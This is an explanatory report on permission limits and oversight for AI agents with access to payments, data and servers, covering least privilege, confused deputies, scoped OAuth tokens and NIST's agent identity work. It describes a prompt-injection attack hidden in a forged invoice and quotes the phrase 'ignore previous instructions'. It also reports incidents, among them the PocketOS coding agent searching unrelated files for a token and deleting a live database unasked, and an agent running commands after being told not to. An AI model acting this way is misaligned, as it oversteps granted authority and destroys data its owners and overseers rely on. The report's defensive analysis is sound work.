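# Oversight and permission limits for AI agents with broad access to payment, data and administrative systems

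## What broad access means and how it can be limited

An AI agent uses a language model (software that produces text by predicting what comes next) to choose actions in pursuit of a goal, and carries them out through software tools. Organisations now connect agents to their email, customer records, bank accounts and servers. An agent with broad access to those systems can do much of what a trusted employee can do there. Most methods for limiting such agents come from computer security and accounting, and nearly all are older than language models.

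On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US civilian agency for cyber security, announced guidance that it had written with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, published by the Australian Signals Directorate as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that rules out letting an agent pay a bill. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes enterprises that are nonetheless deploying agents rapidly and putting features ahead of security.

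### A finance agent and its key

Suppose a wholesaler sets up an agent to process the 400 invoices it receives each month. The agent reads each invoice in a shared mailbox, compares it with the purchase order, pays the supplier through the bank's software interface and enters the payment in the ledger.

The wholesaler is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Older security writing uses the word differently. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that engineers still cite, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, which here would be the agent itself.

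To pay anybody, the agent needs a *credential*, a secret or signed object that the bank's system accepts as proof of a right to act. The simplest kind is an API key, a long string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The credential's *scope* is the set of actions and resources it allows. The bank might issue a key that allows only payments of up to £5,000 to suppliers on an approved list, or one that allows everything the company's treasurer can do. The broader key takes less work to set up. NIST warns that fixed API keys tend to give broad access and do not prove identity, so anyone who finds one can use it. It also warns that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Newer token formats can have a narrower scope and expire sooner.

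Access can also be broad in time. An agent has *standing access* if its key works even when no task needs it, such as when no invoice is waiting. Combining permissions broadens access too, which is easier to miss. The finance agent reads text from strangers, moves money, and writes the ledger the owner would check for wrong payments. Each permission seems reasonable for the job, but together they let one agent make a bad payment and record it as a good one. If the agent has a second agent match purchase orders, it passes on some of its authority (*delegation*), and the wholesaler also has to know what the second agent can access.

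### Neither a script nor a clerk

A fixed script could also pay invoices. It would look up the order number, pay if the amounts match and stop if they don't, the same way every time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, in which the model and its tools follow code paths that a programmer wrote beforehand, from agents, which direct their own process and use of tools. An agent told to clear the overdue invoices by month end may search old email for a missing purchase order, write to the supplier or create a new supplier record, although nobody specified those steps. This flexibility is most of the agent's value, but it also means that nobody can tell what the agent will do by reading the program in advance.

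*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the GPT-4 period, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate them, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Because each can blame the others, the white paper starts from the principle that at least one person or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated harm that an agent directly causes.

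A clerk chooses steps much as the agent does, but more slowly, so a clerk who misunderstands a rule might pay only a few invoices wrongly before a colleague notices. The agent could pay all 400 wrongly in that time. NIST adds that agents may try many paths to a goal and use unexpected tools or data, which can result in entire datasets being deleted. In 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS.

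The remaining difference is that text can steer the agent, and this one has no good parallel among clerks.

### The forged invoice

An email arrives with an invoice for £4,860 from what looks like a regular supplier. The forger has added white text, invisible to a person on the white page, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance director has approved the change. The hidden text also includes an instruction for the system processing the document to pay the full overdue balance to the new account at once.

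*Prompt injection* is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. For example, an agent may treat a paragraph hidden in an invoice as an order. Forged invoices also fool clerks, but they do it by lying about facts. A clerk still knows that an invoice is a request from outside and that orders come from the manager.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. The article explains why by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no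 such separation. It receives the wholesaler's instructions and the forger's paragraph as one run of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can train a model to favour the real instructions, or mark off the untrusted part, and both help. Filters for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" help little, because an attacker can reword the attack in endless ways.

The injected paragraph is dangerous because the agent can log in to the wholesaler's bank, which the forger cannot do. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for them.

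The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a file in a directory called SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. Users could name a file of their own to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file instead. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

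Hardy traced the problem to a program that "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and its own licence over the directory, and that cannot specify which it is using. The fault was not in any single line of the compiler. His remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and permits its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

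*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal definition of a confused deputy. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of actor and resource, an agent is a confused deputy when (user, resource) is not in *R*, (agent, resource) is in *R*, and the agent accesses the resource for the user anyway. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can read the personnel database and the employee can't. This definition covers only logged-in users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) and David C also apply the idea to injected text, and only this wider usage fits the forged invoice.

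Hardy's remedy would partly work on the finance agent. If the wholesaler gave it, for each invoice, a ticket good only for paying that supplier's known account up to the amount of the order, the hidden paragraph could not make it use that ticket to pay another account or a larger sum. But Hardy's compiler could be relied on to use the right ticket once it had one, whereas a model that holds several tickets chooses among them based on the text it reads, including the forger's. That is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and wants the firm limits in ordinary software outside the model. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the finance agent should only be able to ask for payment while it reads an invoice, because that is all the supplier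 could do.

### Four rules from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information in computers that many people share. Four of them matter most for agents.

*Least privilege* means that every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. The finance agent needs access to only one mailbox and has no reason to open accounts. The rule limits the damage from errors, though it does not prevent them, and leaves an investigator fewer programs to examine afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario without this rule, in which an organisation gives a software-update agent write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it.

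The second rule, *complete mediation*, is to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. For an agent, the natural time to check is when it calls a tool, and Surapani and colleagues organise their review of 89 sources around that moment. They argue that the system must establish whose authority the agent is using, for which task, and whether the action falls within what that person delegated, because a valid key alone establishes very little. They count enforcement at the tool call among the main unsolved problems.

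Refusing by default (*fail-safe defaults*) makes mistakes easier to detect. If the wholesaler keeps a list of accounts the agent may pay and somebody forgets to add a supplier, the payment fails, the supplier complains, and someone corrects the list within days. If it instead keeps a list of accounts the agent may *not* pay and somebody forgets one, the payment goes through and perhaps nobody ever notices.

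The last limit is a lock that needs two keys, which Saltzer and Schroeder called *separation of privilege*. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. The protection comes from giving the keys to distinct people, programs or organisations, so that no single accident or deception can open the lock. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same invoice are poor key-holders, because one paragraph hidden in the invoice may sway both.

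Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one may still be sound, but someone should be able to explain why it is.

### Before, during and after

Limits on an agent take effect at different times, and a limit at one time rarely makes up for the lack of one at another.

Some limits, such as the scope of the agent's key, the approved list and the cap on each payment, are set before the agent starts. They hold however badly the model behaves, but they depend on someone foreseeing what could go wrong. For example, a cap of £5,000 per payment doesn't prevent twenty payments of £4,900 unless there is also a cap on the daily total.

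Other limits operate while the agent acts. A *policy engine* is ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each action by fixed rules. It can compare the account number on a payment with the approved list, and a forger's paragraph in the invoice has no effect on it because it never interprets the invoice. But it will approve a payment to a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, unless somebody has written a rule about deliveries. A person might catch that mistake, but people who face a stream of approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex, which is usually called consent fatigue or *approval fatigue*. NIST treats heavy reliance on such requests as a severe risk in its own right.

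*Revocation* is the withdrawal of access already granted, so that later attempts to use it fail. Saltzer and Schroeder saw that it is hard to time. If the owner lets the current user finish, the owner may lose what the withdrawal was meant to protect, but cutting off access at once may ruin legitimate work in progress. For the wholesaler, an abrupt cut-off might leave payments that the bank has made but the ledger doesn't show. Revocation also doesn't recover money that has already been sent.

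Reviewing actions afterwards requires an *audit trail*, a record of who did what, when and under whose authority. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that computers could rely on such records in place of prevention, because a clever attacker can undo the traces. With agents, the logs can also look normal during an attack. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's wide permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show nothing unusual because a trusted agent performed every action. A useful trail therefore has to include the request that led to each action and where that request came from, and the agent should not be able to edit the trail.

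### Duties inside a firm, powers between institutions

Accountants use *separation of duties*, which means dividing a sensitive transaction so that no single actor can complete it alone. For example, one person adds a supplier, another enters the invoice, and a third releases the money. In the 1980s, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney wrote a paper urging computer security specialists to recognize the importance of such commercial controls. Their paper prompted the workshop described in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. A firm can apply the same rule to its finance agent by letting it prepare payments and having someone else release them.

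But all of those people answer to the same management, so the control fails if the owner orders all three to let a payment through. *Separation of powers* addresses this by dividing rule-making, execution and adjudication among institutions that can check one another. It only works if none of them can dismiss the others. It matters most when the body granting access is a government, or is so powerful that its internal controls protect nobody outside it.

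*Judicial review* belongs to this second arrangement. A court examines whether an official act was within the law, and can stop the act or set it aside. An ordinary auditor compares the record with the rules and reports to whoever commissioned the audit, who may then do nothing. A court can hear a complaint from an outsider affected by the act, decide what the rule means, and issue an order binding the institution, sometimes before the act is complete. Judicial review can be slow, and the court decides only whether the act was lawful, not whether it was wise. It applies to public bodies, so a supplier in dispute with the wholesaler would bring an ordinary civil claim instead.

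Whether the agent works for a wholesaler or a ministry, four questions show where its limits come from:

- Who grants the access? It may be the treasurer, after some thought, or an engineer who pasted in a key to get a demonstration working.
- Who checks its use? A check at the moment of payment can stop the payment, and one at the end of the month can't.
- Who can withdraw it? The bank can cancel the key in seconds, provided somebody at the wholesaler notices the trouble and knows which key to cancel.
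- Who reads the record? If the only reader is the manager who granted the access, an outsider has little reason to trust it.

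## A coding agent deletes a company's database: PocketOS, 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments, customers and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and wrote code with Cursor, an editor whose built-in agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. In April 2026 the agent deleted PocketOS's live database while working on something else. Almost all public information about the incident comes from two parties with an interest in defending themselves. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and Railway in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Three days later, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the hosting company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

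They agree on the main steps. The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a test version of a system where developers try out changes before customers see them, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway *volume*, the virtual disk that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway's API a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's system carried out the request. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the *production* database, the live one that rental firms were using, and its backups were lost too.

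Crane had therefore granted the access himself, without knowing how broad it was. Railway's system checked that the token was valid but not what task it was being used for. Crane could have cancelled the token, but the deletion took nine seconds, which was too little time for anyone to do so.

### The date, and how much came back

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane posted about it the next day, writing that it happened "yesterday afternoon" and that 23 April was the day before the incident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also give 24 April. Leib's (2026) ABC News article, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies that it happened on Saturday, but that was the day Crane posted. The article also mistakes Cursor for a Railway product.

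Reports of the loss differ mostly because they describe different days. On Saturday PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, the newest it could find. Renters were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer clients who were no longer in the database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything else.

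On Sunday Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane, and both men told Leib that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes began with Sunday's contact, so PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", quoting a relieved post from Crane. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry dated 27 April, still lists "significant data loss", which was true on Saturday. PocketOS most likely went a weekend without three months of data and permanently lost little or none of it, though the claim that "all" of it was recovered comes from Railway. Somebody presumably still had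 to merge the recovered bookings with those that clients had re-entered by hand.

### Four missing limits

A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the loss, because Railway would have refused the deletion. Crane says users can't limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", with an administrator's full powers. Abdelwahab replies that users could create tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious.

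Both can be mostly right, because the narrower tokens restrict where a token works, while Crane needed a restriction on what it can do. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a token confined to the production environment could presumably still have deleted the production volume. Railway offered finer permissions through OAuth, which lets outside apps act for a user, but that was not meant for this kind of token.

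PocketOS had a test environment, but the agent working there could reach a credential that production accepted. Without that access, the same mistake would have destroyed a test database at worst. Separating the two environments' credentials as well as their data would also have been enough to protect production, even without any other limit.

They are also a nuisance to maintain. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Railway* (2026), Cooper complained that staging "always drifts from production", so a change that works in the test version may fail in the live one. He wants each agent to work instead in a *fork*, a fresh copy of the relevant services and data with the personal information altered. The agent tries its change there, and a person approves the result before it goes live. The database copy can be *copy-on-write*, which means it shares storage with the original and saves only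 what changes, so it is easy to make and throw away. Without safe ways to copy data, Cooper said, agents given access to live infrastructure would sooner or later destroy somebody's production database. But a fork protects the original data only if the agent can't reach it, and the PocketOS agent could reach the live data.

Railway's API also carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. An agent can confirm a deletion by typing the volume's name, so Crane wants a confirmation that no agent can complete, such as a text message to a person. That would probably have prevented this deletion, since a message about deleting a production volume would have surprised him. But it would also interfere with ordinary automation. Abdelwahab notes that deployment scripts have long relied on the API to act on any authenticated request, and a script that runs at night can't wait for someone to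 read a text.

Backups stored elsewhere would have made the deletion much less serious, though they would not have prevented it. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists among the feature's limitations that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer, tlonny, had worried about this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, and another user suggested keeping a copy off site. With a nightly off-site copy, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings on Saturday instead of three months.

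Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of the Postgres database, suggests keeping that copy in a separate storage area, either on Railway or with another provider. Another provider looks safer, because an account-wide token opens everything in the customer's Railway account, perhaps including the storage area with the spare copy. Railway also keeps its own off-site "disaster backups" for all customers, and its account of the recovery suggests that PocketOS got its data back from copies that neither Crane nor the agent could see.

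### A deletion that can be undone

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard could already restore it within 48 hours. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, someone who appears to be on Railway's staff explained to a customer, sungkhum, that the agent had used an older API call without that delay. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that API deletions now work the same way as dashboard deletions. A request to delete a volume still succeeds, but Railway keeps the data for 48 hours and the customer can restore it. Railway also delays deleting the backups.

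Unlike the other three preventive limits, the delay doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing a particular misuse. To scope the token properly, somebody at PocketOS or Railway had to imagine that a program might pick up a domain token and use it on a disk. The delay applies whether the request comes from a confused agent, a faulty script, a tired engineer or a thief with a stolen token, and Railway doesn't have to work out which of them sent it or whether it was sensible. Scripts can run as before because they don't have to wait for anyone. Bad deletions are as likely as before, but most of them should now cause the customer an interruption rather than a loss of data.

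However, someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but if a volume is deleted on a Friday afternoon, a company that closes for the weekend could return on Monday to find its data gone. Railway emails the customer a link for restoring the volume, but someone has to read the email in time.

The delay also covers only the actions that Railway has applied it to. In May 2026 a customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked for help after accidentally replacing a database volume. The customer was told that a deleted volume can be restored within 48 hours, but that there is "no path forward" for a wiped one. An agent with a database password could also empty the tables without deleting the volume. However, Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which rebuilds a database as it stood at any moment in roughly the past four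 weeks, if the customer switched it on beforehand. Abdelwahab writes that the PocketOS problem "can't happen moving forward", which is fair for that API call but too strong for accidental data loss in general.

Railway's own agent, a chat assistant in the dashboard, follows a stricter version of the same idea. It lists destructive changes for the user to review, and they take effect only when the user deploys them. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), posted later in May, reported a data loss much like Crane's. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded", so the original data should still be there. Cursor's agent did not go through this review because it sent its request straight to the API.

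Some harms cannot be undone. Railway can keep a deleted disk for two days, but nobody can take back a leaked customer list, and a payment may be just as final. For payments, the closest equivalent to Railway's two-day window is a delay before the money is sent, such as holding the first payment to any new account for a day.

### Disobedient agent or careless access

The incident can be read as an agent ignoring its instructions. It deleted something without being asked and searched unrelated files for a way to do it. Crane had put safety rules in the project's configuration, and he quotes a promise in Cursor's documentation of guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments. He also lists earlier failures, including one in December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged this, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team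 admitted to a critical bug in that case. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement about PocketOS when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

Crane supports this reading mainly with the agent's "confession". When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as the agent "on the record". But a language model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, by continuing the text it has been given. Here that text included a set of rules, a disastrous deletion and Crane's question. An apology that goes through the rules one by one is a likely continuation whatever led to the deletion. Live Science adds that agents can be sycophantic, telling users what seems likely to appease them.

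The guess about staging may well be what went wrong, but the confession isn't enough to establish that, or to show guilt or a motive. The files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the text it generated before the deletion would be better evidence. The confession is also an unreliable guide to the rules. It quotes a rule from the agent's system instructions that forbids destructive git commands, which alter a project's code history. Deleting a disk through a hosting company's API isn't a git command, although it is worse, as the agent acknowledged.

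The other reading is that the access was badly configured and the agent was merely the first to run into the problem. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions and called an old endpoint that lacked the delay. Each side has reasons for its emphasis. Railway wants people to keep connecting agents to its service, and Crane has little to gain from dwelling on the token he left in a file or the off-site copy he didn't keep. Yet Crane's own view is close to this second reading. He argues that instructions to a model are only advice, so the tokens and the API have to enforce the limits.

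The agent's behaviour led to a deletion that Friday, and its access allowed that deletion to destroy the live database. Access is the first thing to fix, because a customer can change a token today but can't retrain the model, and even an agent that follows its rules 999 times in 1,000 will sometimes break them if it works all day. The agent's conduct still matters, because many developers' machines hold forgotten credentials, which do less harm among people who wouldn't search for one after a failed test. An agent that does search effectively has access to every credential it can find, whatever its owner meant to give it.

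### Amazon's Kiro and a ServiceNow test

Amazon had already had a similar dispute. In December 2025, a disruption in one region of mainland China affected a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, use to track their spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon disputed the cause, blaming user error, specifically a role with broader permissions than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

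That may be true, but it doesn't rule out the newspaper's version, since an agent can make a poor choice with permissions it should never have had. Outsiders have less evidence here than in the PocketOS case, where the owner of the data published the command itself. In response, Amazon began requiring a second person to review access to production, a limit that works whichever account of Kiro is right.

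ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, found a different weakness in an internal test, in which an HR agent was persuaded to change salaries. An agent whose job includes updating pay records can do this without a stray token, and a separate test environment does not help once the agent works on real records. As with the forged invoice, the danger is a confused deputy. The test shows that persuasion can work, but not how often it would.

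The change is easy to undo at first, because the old salary is a single number in a record, but harder once the money has reached someone's bank account. A company could let the agent enter changes but apply them only at the next payroll run, after someone who took no part in the conversation has read them.

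## Credentials issued to an agent for one task: the NIST agent identity project

The token used to delete PocketOS's database worked for anyone who presented it, and Crane had made it for a different job. NIST is working on an alternative in which an agent has its own credentials, which cover one task and expire soon afterwards. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them, runs the project.

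### From questions to tenets

The project opened on 5 February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper asked for comments on what information an agent's identity should include, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. The last question may be the hardest, because least privilege assumes that somebody knows what the job requires. The paper proposed starting with agents that a business runs itself, such as office assistants, security tools and agents that write and release software, and leaving agents from untrusted outsiders for later.

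In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) counts over 600 formal responses. At a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, he put the number at around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached. He said the larger group of respondents wanted to adapt existing standards, while others wanted a more radical change.

SpruceID (2026), a digital identity company, recommended borrowing heavily from NIST's guidelines on how strongly people must prove who they are when they log in. A commenter from another company, Hushmesh, took the opposite view in a reply to NIST's August blog post on the problems it was seeing. The commenter argued that agents working across several companies need a new foundation, because an agent inherits the weaknesses of whoever runs it, including their staff and key management. Neither company is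 neutral, since both work on identity technology.

Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published NIST's ten tenets on 27 October with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. In plain words, and as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, the tenets call for the following:

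- Every agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and the organisation can trace it to whoever launched it.
- The agent has as little access as possible, for a limited time, and the organisation can withdraw it.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The rules on what an agent may do stay separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try, and the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer.
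- The system records the agent's actions in a trail that the agent can't alter and that shows any tampering.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update does not say which ones fall short, but NIST's earlier publications suggest where the gaps are. In August NIST wrote that organisations can already issue narrow tokens that work with only one recipient, so limited and temporary access mostly requires using what exists. It also wrote that there may be no standards for when and how to involve a person, and that work on tying consumers' agents to their owners' identities was still early. Passing reduced authority through several agents also depends on unfinished specifications. Booth and colleagues had asked how to make an agent's log of its actions and intentions tamper-proof, which is harder for intentions because the agent has to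 report them.

NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI) is open for comment on a rolling basis. NIST plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, then a practice guide with working examples.

### Why passwords and long-lived keys fail

Suppose the wholesaler's treasurer gives the finance agent her own bank password. The bank's log will show that she made every payment, including any the agent made because of a forged invoice, so investigators can't tell from the log which of them was responsible. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards organisation, describes sharing passwords with agents as normal across industries and no different from giving another person your password.

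Sharing the treasurer's password with the agent removes *non-repudiation*, the ability to show later that a particular party took an action. She could deny a payment she had made herself as credibly as one the agent had made. The shared password also gives the agent all of her access, including to the payroll. To cut the agent off, she would have to change the password she uses for everything else.

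The same confusion can arise without anyone sharing a password. Many developers run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, so every command an agent runs appears to come from the developer. NIST recommends confining such agents to a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the machine where they can run code without reaching the rest of it.

A separate API key for the agent makes the log clearer, but it is a *bearer* credential, which means it works for whoever holds it. If a thief used the key, the bank would record the payments as the agent's. If ten employees share the agent, the key alone doesn't show which of them requested a payment. A long-lived key also stays useful to a thief until somebody cancels it.

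### Delegated access, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets one application use part of someone's account at another service without getting the password. Most people have seen it as the screen where they approve an app's access to their calendar. The finance agent could use it as follows.

The agent's software sends the treasurer to the bank's login page with a request for permission to make supplier payments. She logs in there, so the agent never receives her password. The bank shows her the permission requested, and she approves or refuses it.

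If she agrees, the bank's *authorisation server*, the system that issues tokens, sends a short-lived code back through her browser. The agent's software exchanges this code for an access token over a direct connection, which keeps the token out of the browser. The token is a piece of text that the bank has signed, so changing it invalidates the signature.

The bank issues the token for a named recipient, its payments service, and other services should refuse it. This restriction matters more when an agent uses many tools, because a malicious tool that receives a token meant for itself can't use it at the bank. The token also has a scope, which here allows payments but not new accounts, and an expiry time. If it expires after five minutes, a thief who finds it in yesterday's log can't use it.

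Because access tokens expire quickly, an agent that works all month needs many of them, and the treasurer won't log in every five minutes. OAuth therefore allows a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that the software exchanges for new access tokens. This moves some of the risk to the refresh token, which the wholesaler has to protect and be able to cancel.

The last protection is proof that the sender holds a key matching the token. One method is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP). The agent's software creates two linked keys, keeps the private one and gives the bank the public one. The bank puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the software sends a new note, signed with the private key, stating the kind of request, its destination and the time. The bank checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token. A thief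 who has copied only the token can't sign the note.

DPoP would have made a token found in a stray file useless to the PocketOS agent, unless the agent could also reach the private key. It doesn't protect against the forged invoice, because an agent that obeys the hidden paragraph signs the request itself with the right key.

### A token for one invoice

Suppose the wholesaler owes a supplier called Harlow Packaging £3,200 for order 7714. A token for paying that invoice might have these fields, with values in words where a real token would have codes:

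| Field | Example value | What the bank does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The bank's authorisation server | Checks the signature with that server's public key |
| `sub` (subject) | The treasurer | Looks up what she may do |
| `act` (actor) | The finance agent | Looks up what the agent may do, and logs both names |
| `aud` (audience) | The bank's payments service | Refuses the token at any other service |
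| `scope` | Make payments | Refuses any other kind of action |
| `authorization_details` | Up to £3,200 to Harlow's known account, for order 7714 | Compares the payment with these limits |
| `exp` (expiry) | 10:05 on 3 November 2026 | Refuses the token from then on |
| `jti` (token identifier) | A unique number | Recognises a token it has seen before |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | Checks the sender's signed note |

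The `act` field solves the treasurer's problem with the log because, together with `sub`, it records that the finance agent made the payment for her. Basic OAuth identifies the user and the application, but a software company's customers might all use the same application, so this may not identify the particular agent. The `act` field comes from an extension called *token exchange*, in which an agent presents the user's token with proof of its own identity and receives a new token naming both. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* includes token exchange in its design for company agents. According to Infosys, these agents can act for several people within a single task.

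The payment limits come from another extension, Rich Authorization Requests (RAR). An ordinary OAuth scope is a fixed label, such as "make payments", that can't include an amount or an account number. NIST explains that concern about such coarse labels led to RAR, which lets software request detailed permissions.

These fields help only if software that never reads Harlow's invoice fills them in from the purchase order and the supplier record. If the agent reads the invoice and requests a token for the account printed on it, a forger can choose the account. The bank also has to refuse a second payment under the same token, since an OAuth access token normally works repeatedly until it expires.

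The treasurer also cannot examine each token if she has to consent to 400 a month. She could instead agree once to a general limit, such as payments of up to £5,000 to approved suppliers, and let the software issue a narrower token for each invoice within that limit.

### Three sets of rights, and what they have in common

An agent working for someone should be able to do only what the user may do, the agent may do and the current task requires. If *U* is the set of actions the user is allowed, *A* the agent's set and *T* the task's, the agent's effective authority *E* is their intersection:

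*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Each set prevents a different problem. *U* prevents the confused deputy problem in the earlier salary example, because the employee has no right to see the figures. *A* blocks the finance agent from the payroll, even though the treasurer can run it. *T* serves the same purpose as Hardy's single-purpose ticket. It allows a payment in this task only to Harlow's known account, even if the treasurer and the agent may both pay new accounts.

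The same rule can apply when the finance agent asks other agents for help. Suppose it asks a matching agent to compare the invoice with the order, and the matching agent asks a warehouse agent whether the boxes arrived. Each new agent starts with the authority of the agent that called it, then loses anything that its own rights or its smaller task don't include:

*E*₁ = *U* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *T*₁

*E*₂ = *E*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *T*₂

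*E*₃ = *E*₂ ∩ *A*₃ ∩ *T*₃

| Agent | What it may do in general | What this task requires | What it can do here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance agent | Pay approved suppliers up to £5,000; read orders and delivery notes | Check and pay order 7714 | Pay Harlow up to £3,200; read the order and delivery note for 7714 |
| Matching agent | Read all orders and delivery notes | Compare the documents for 7714 | Read the order and delivery note for 7714 |
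| Warehouse agent | Read all delivery notes; change stock counts | Confirm the delivery for 7714 | Read the delivery note for 7714 |

The treasurer can read these documents and make larger payments, so her rights don't narrow the agents' permissions in this example. The matching agent can't pay anyone. The warehouse agent can normally change stock counts, but not here, because the matching agent had no such right to pass on. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust*, a specification for systems of many agents, makes this a design principle: "Scope chains only narrow." It also requires a refusal whenever an identity or trust check fails.

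### Why chains are still difficult

The formula is simple, but a system still has to enforce it. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, warns that readers whose systems depend on deep chains of agents should "expect to pioneer".

Passing on an existing token takes less work than getting a narrower one, but if the finance agent forwards its own token, the warehouse agent may be able to pay Harlow. DPoP helps prevent this because the warehouse agent lacks the matching private key, though the agents then have to contact an authorisation server at every step.

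The warehouse agent probably also has credentials for its everyday work. If it uses those to answer the matching agent's request, the stock system checks only the warehouse agent's own rights and lets it change stock counts. The Tymshare compiler had the same problem. Permissions narrow along the chain only if the stock system requires the token issued for this task.

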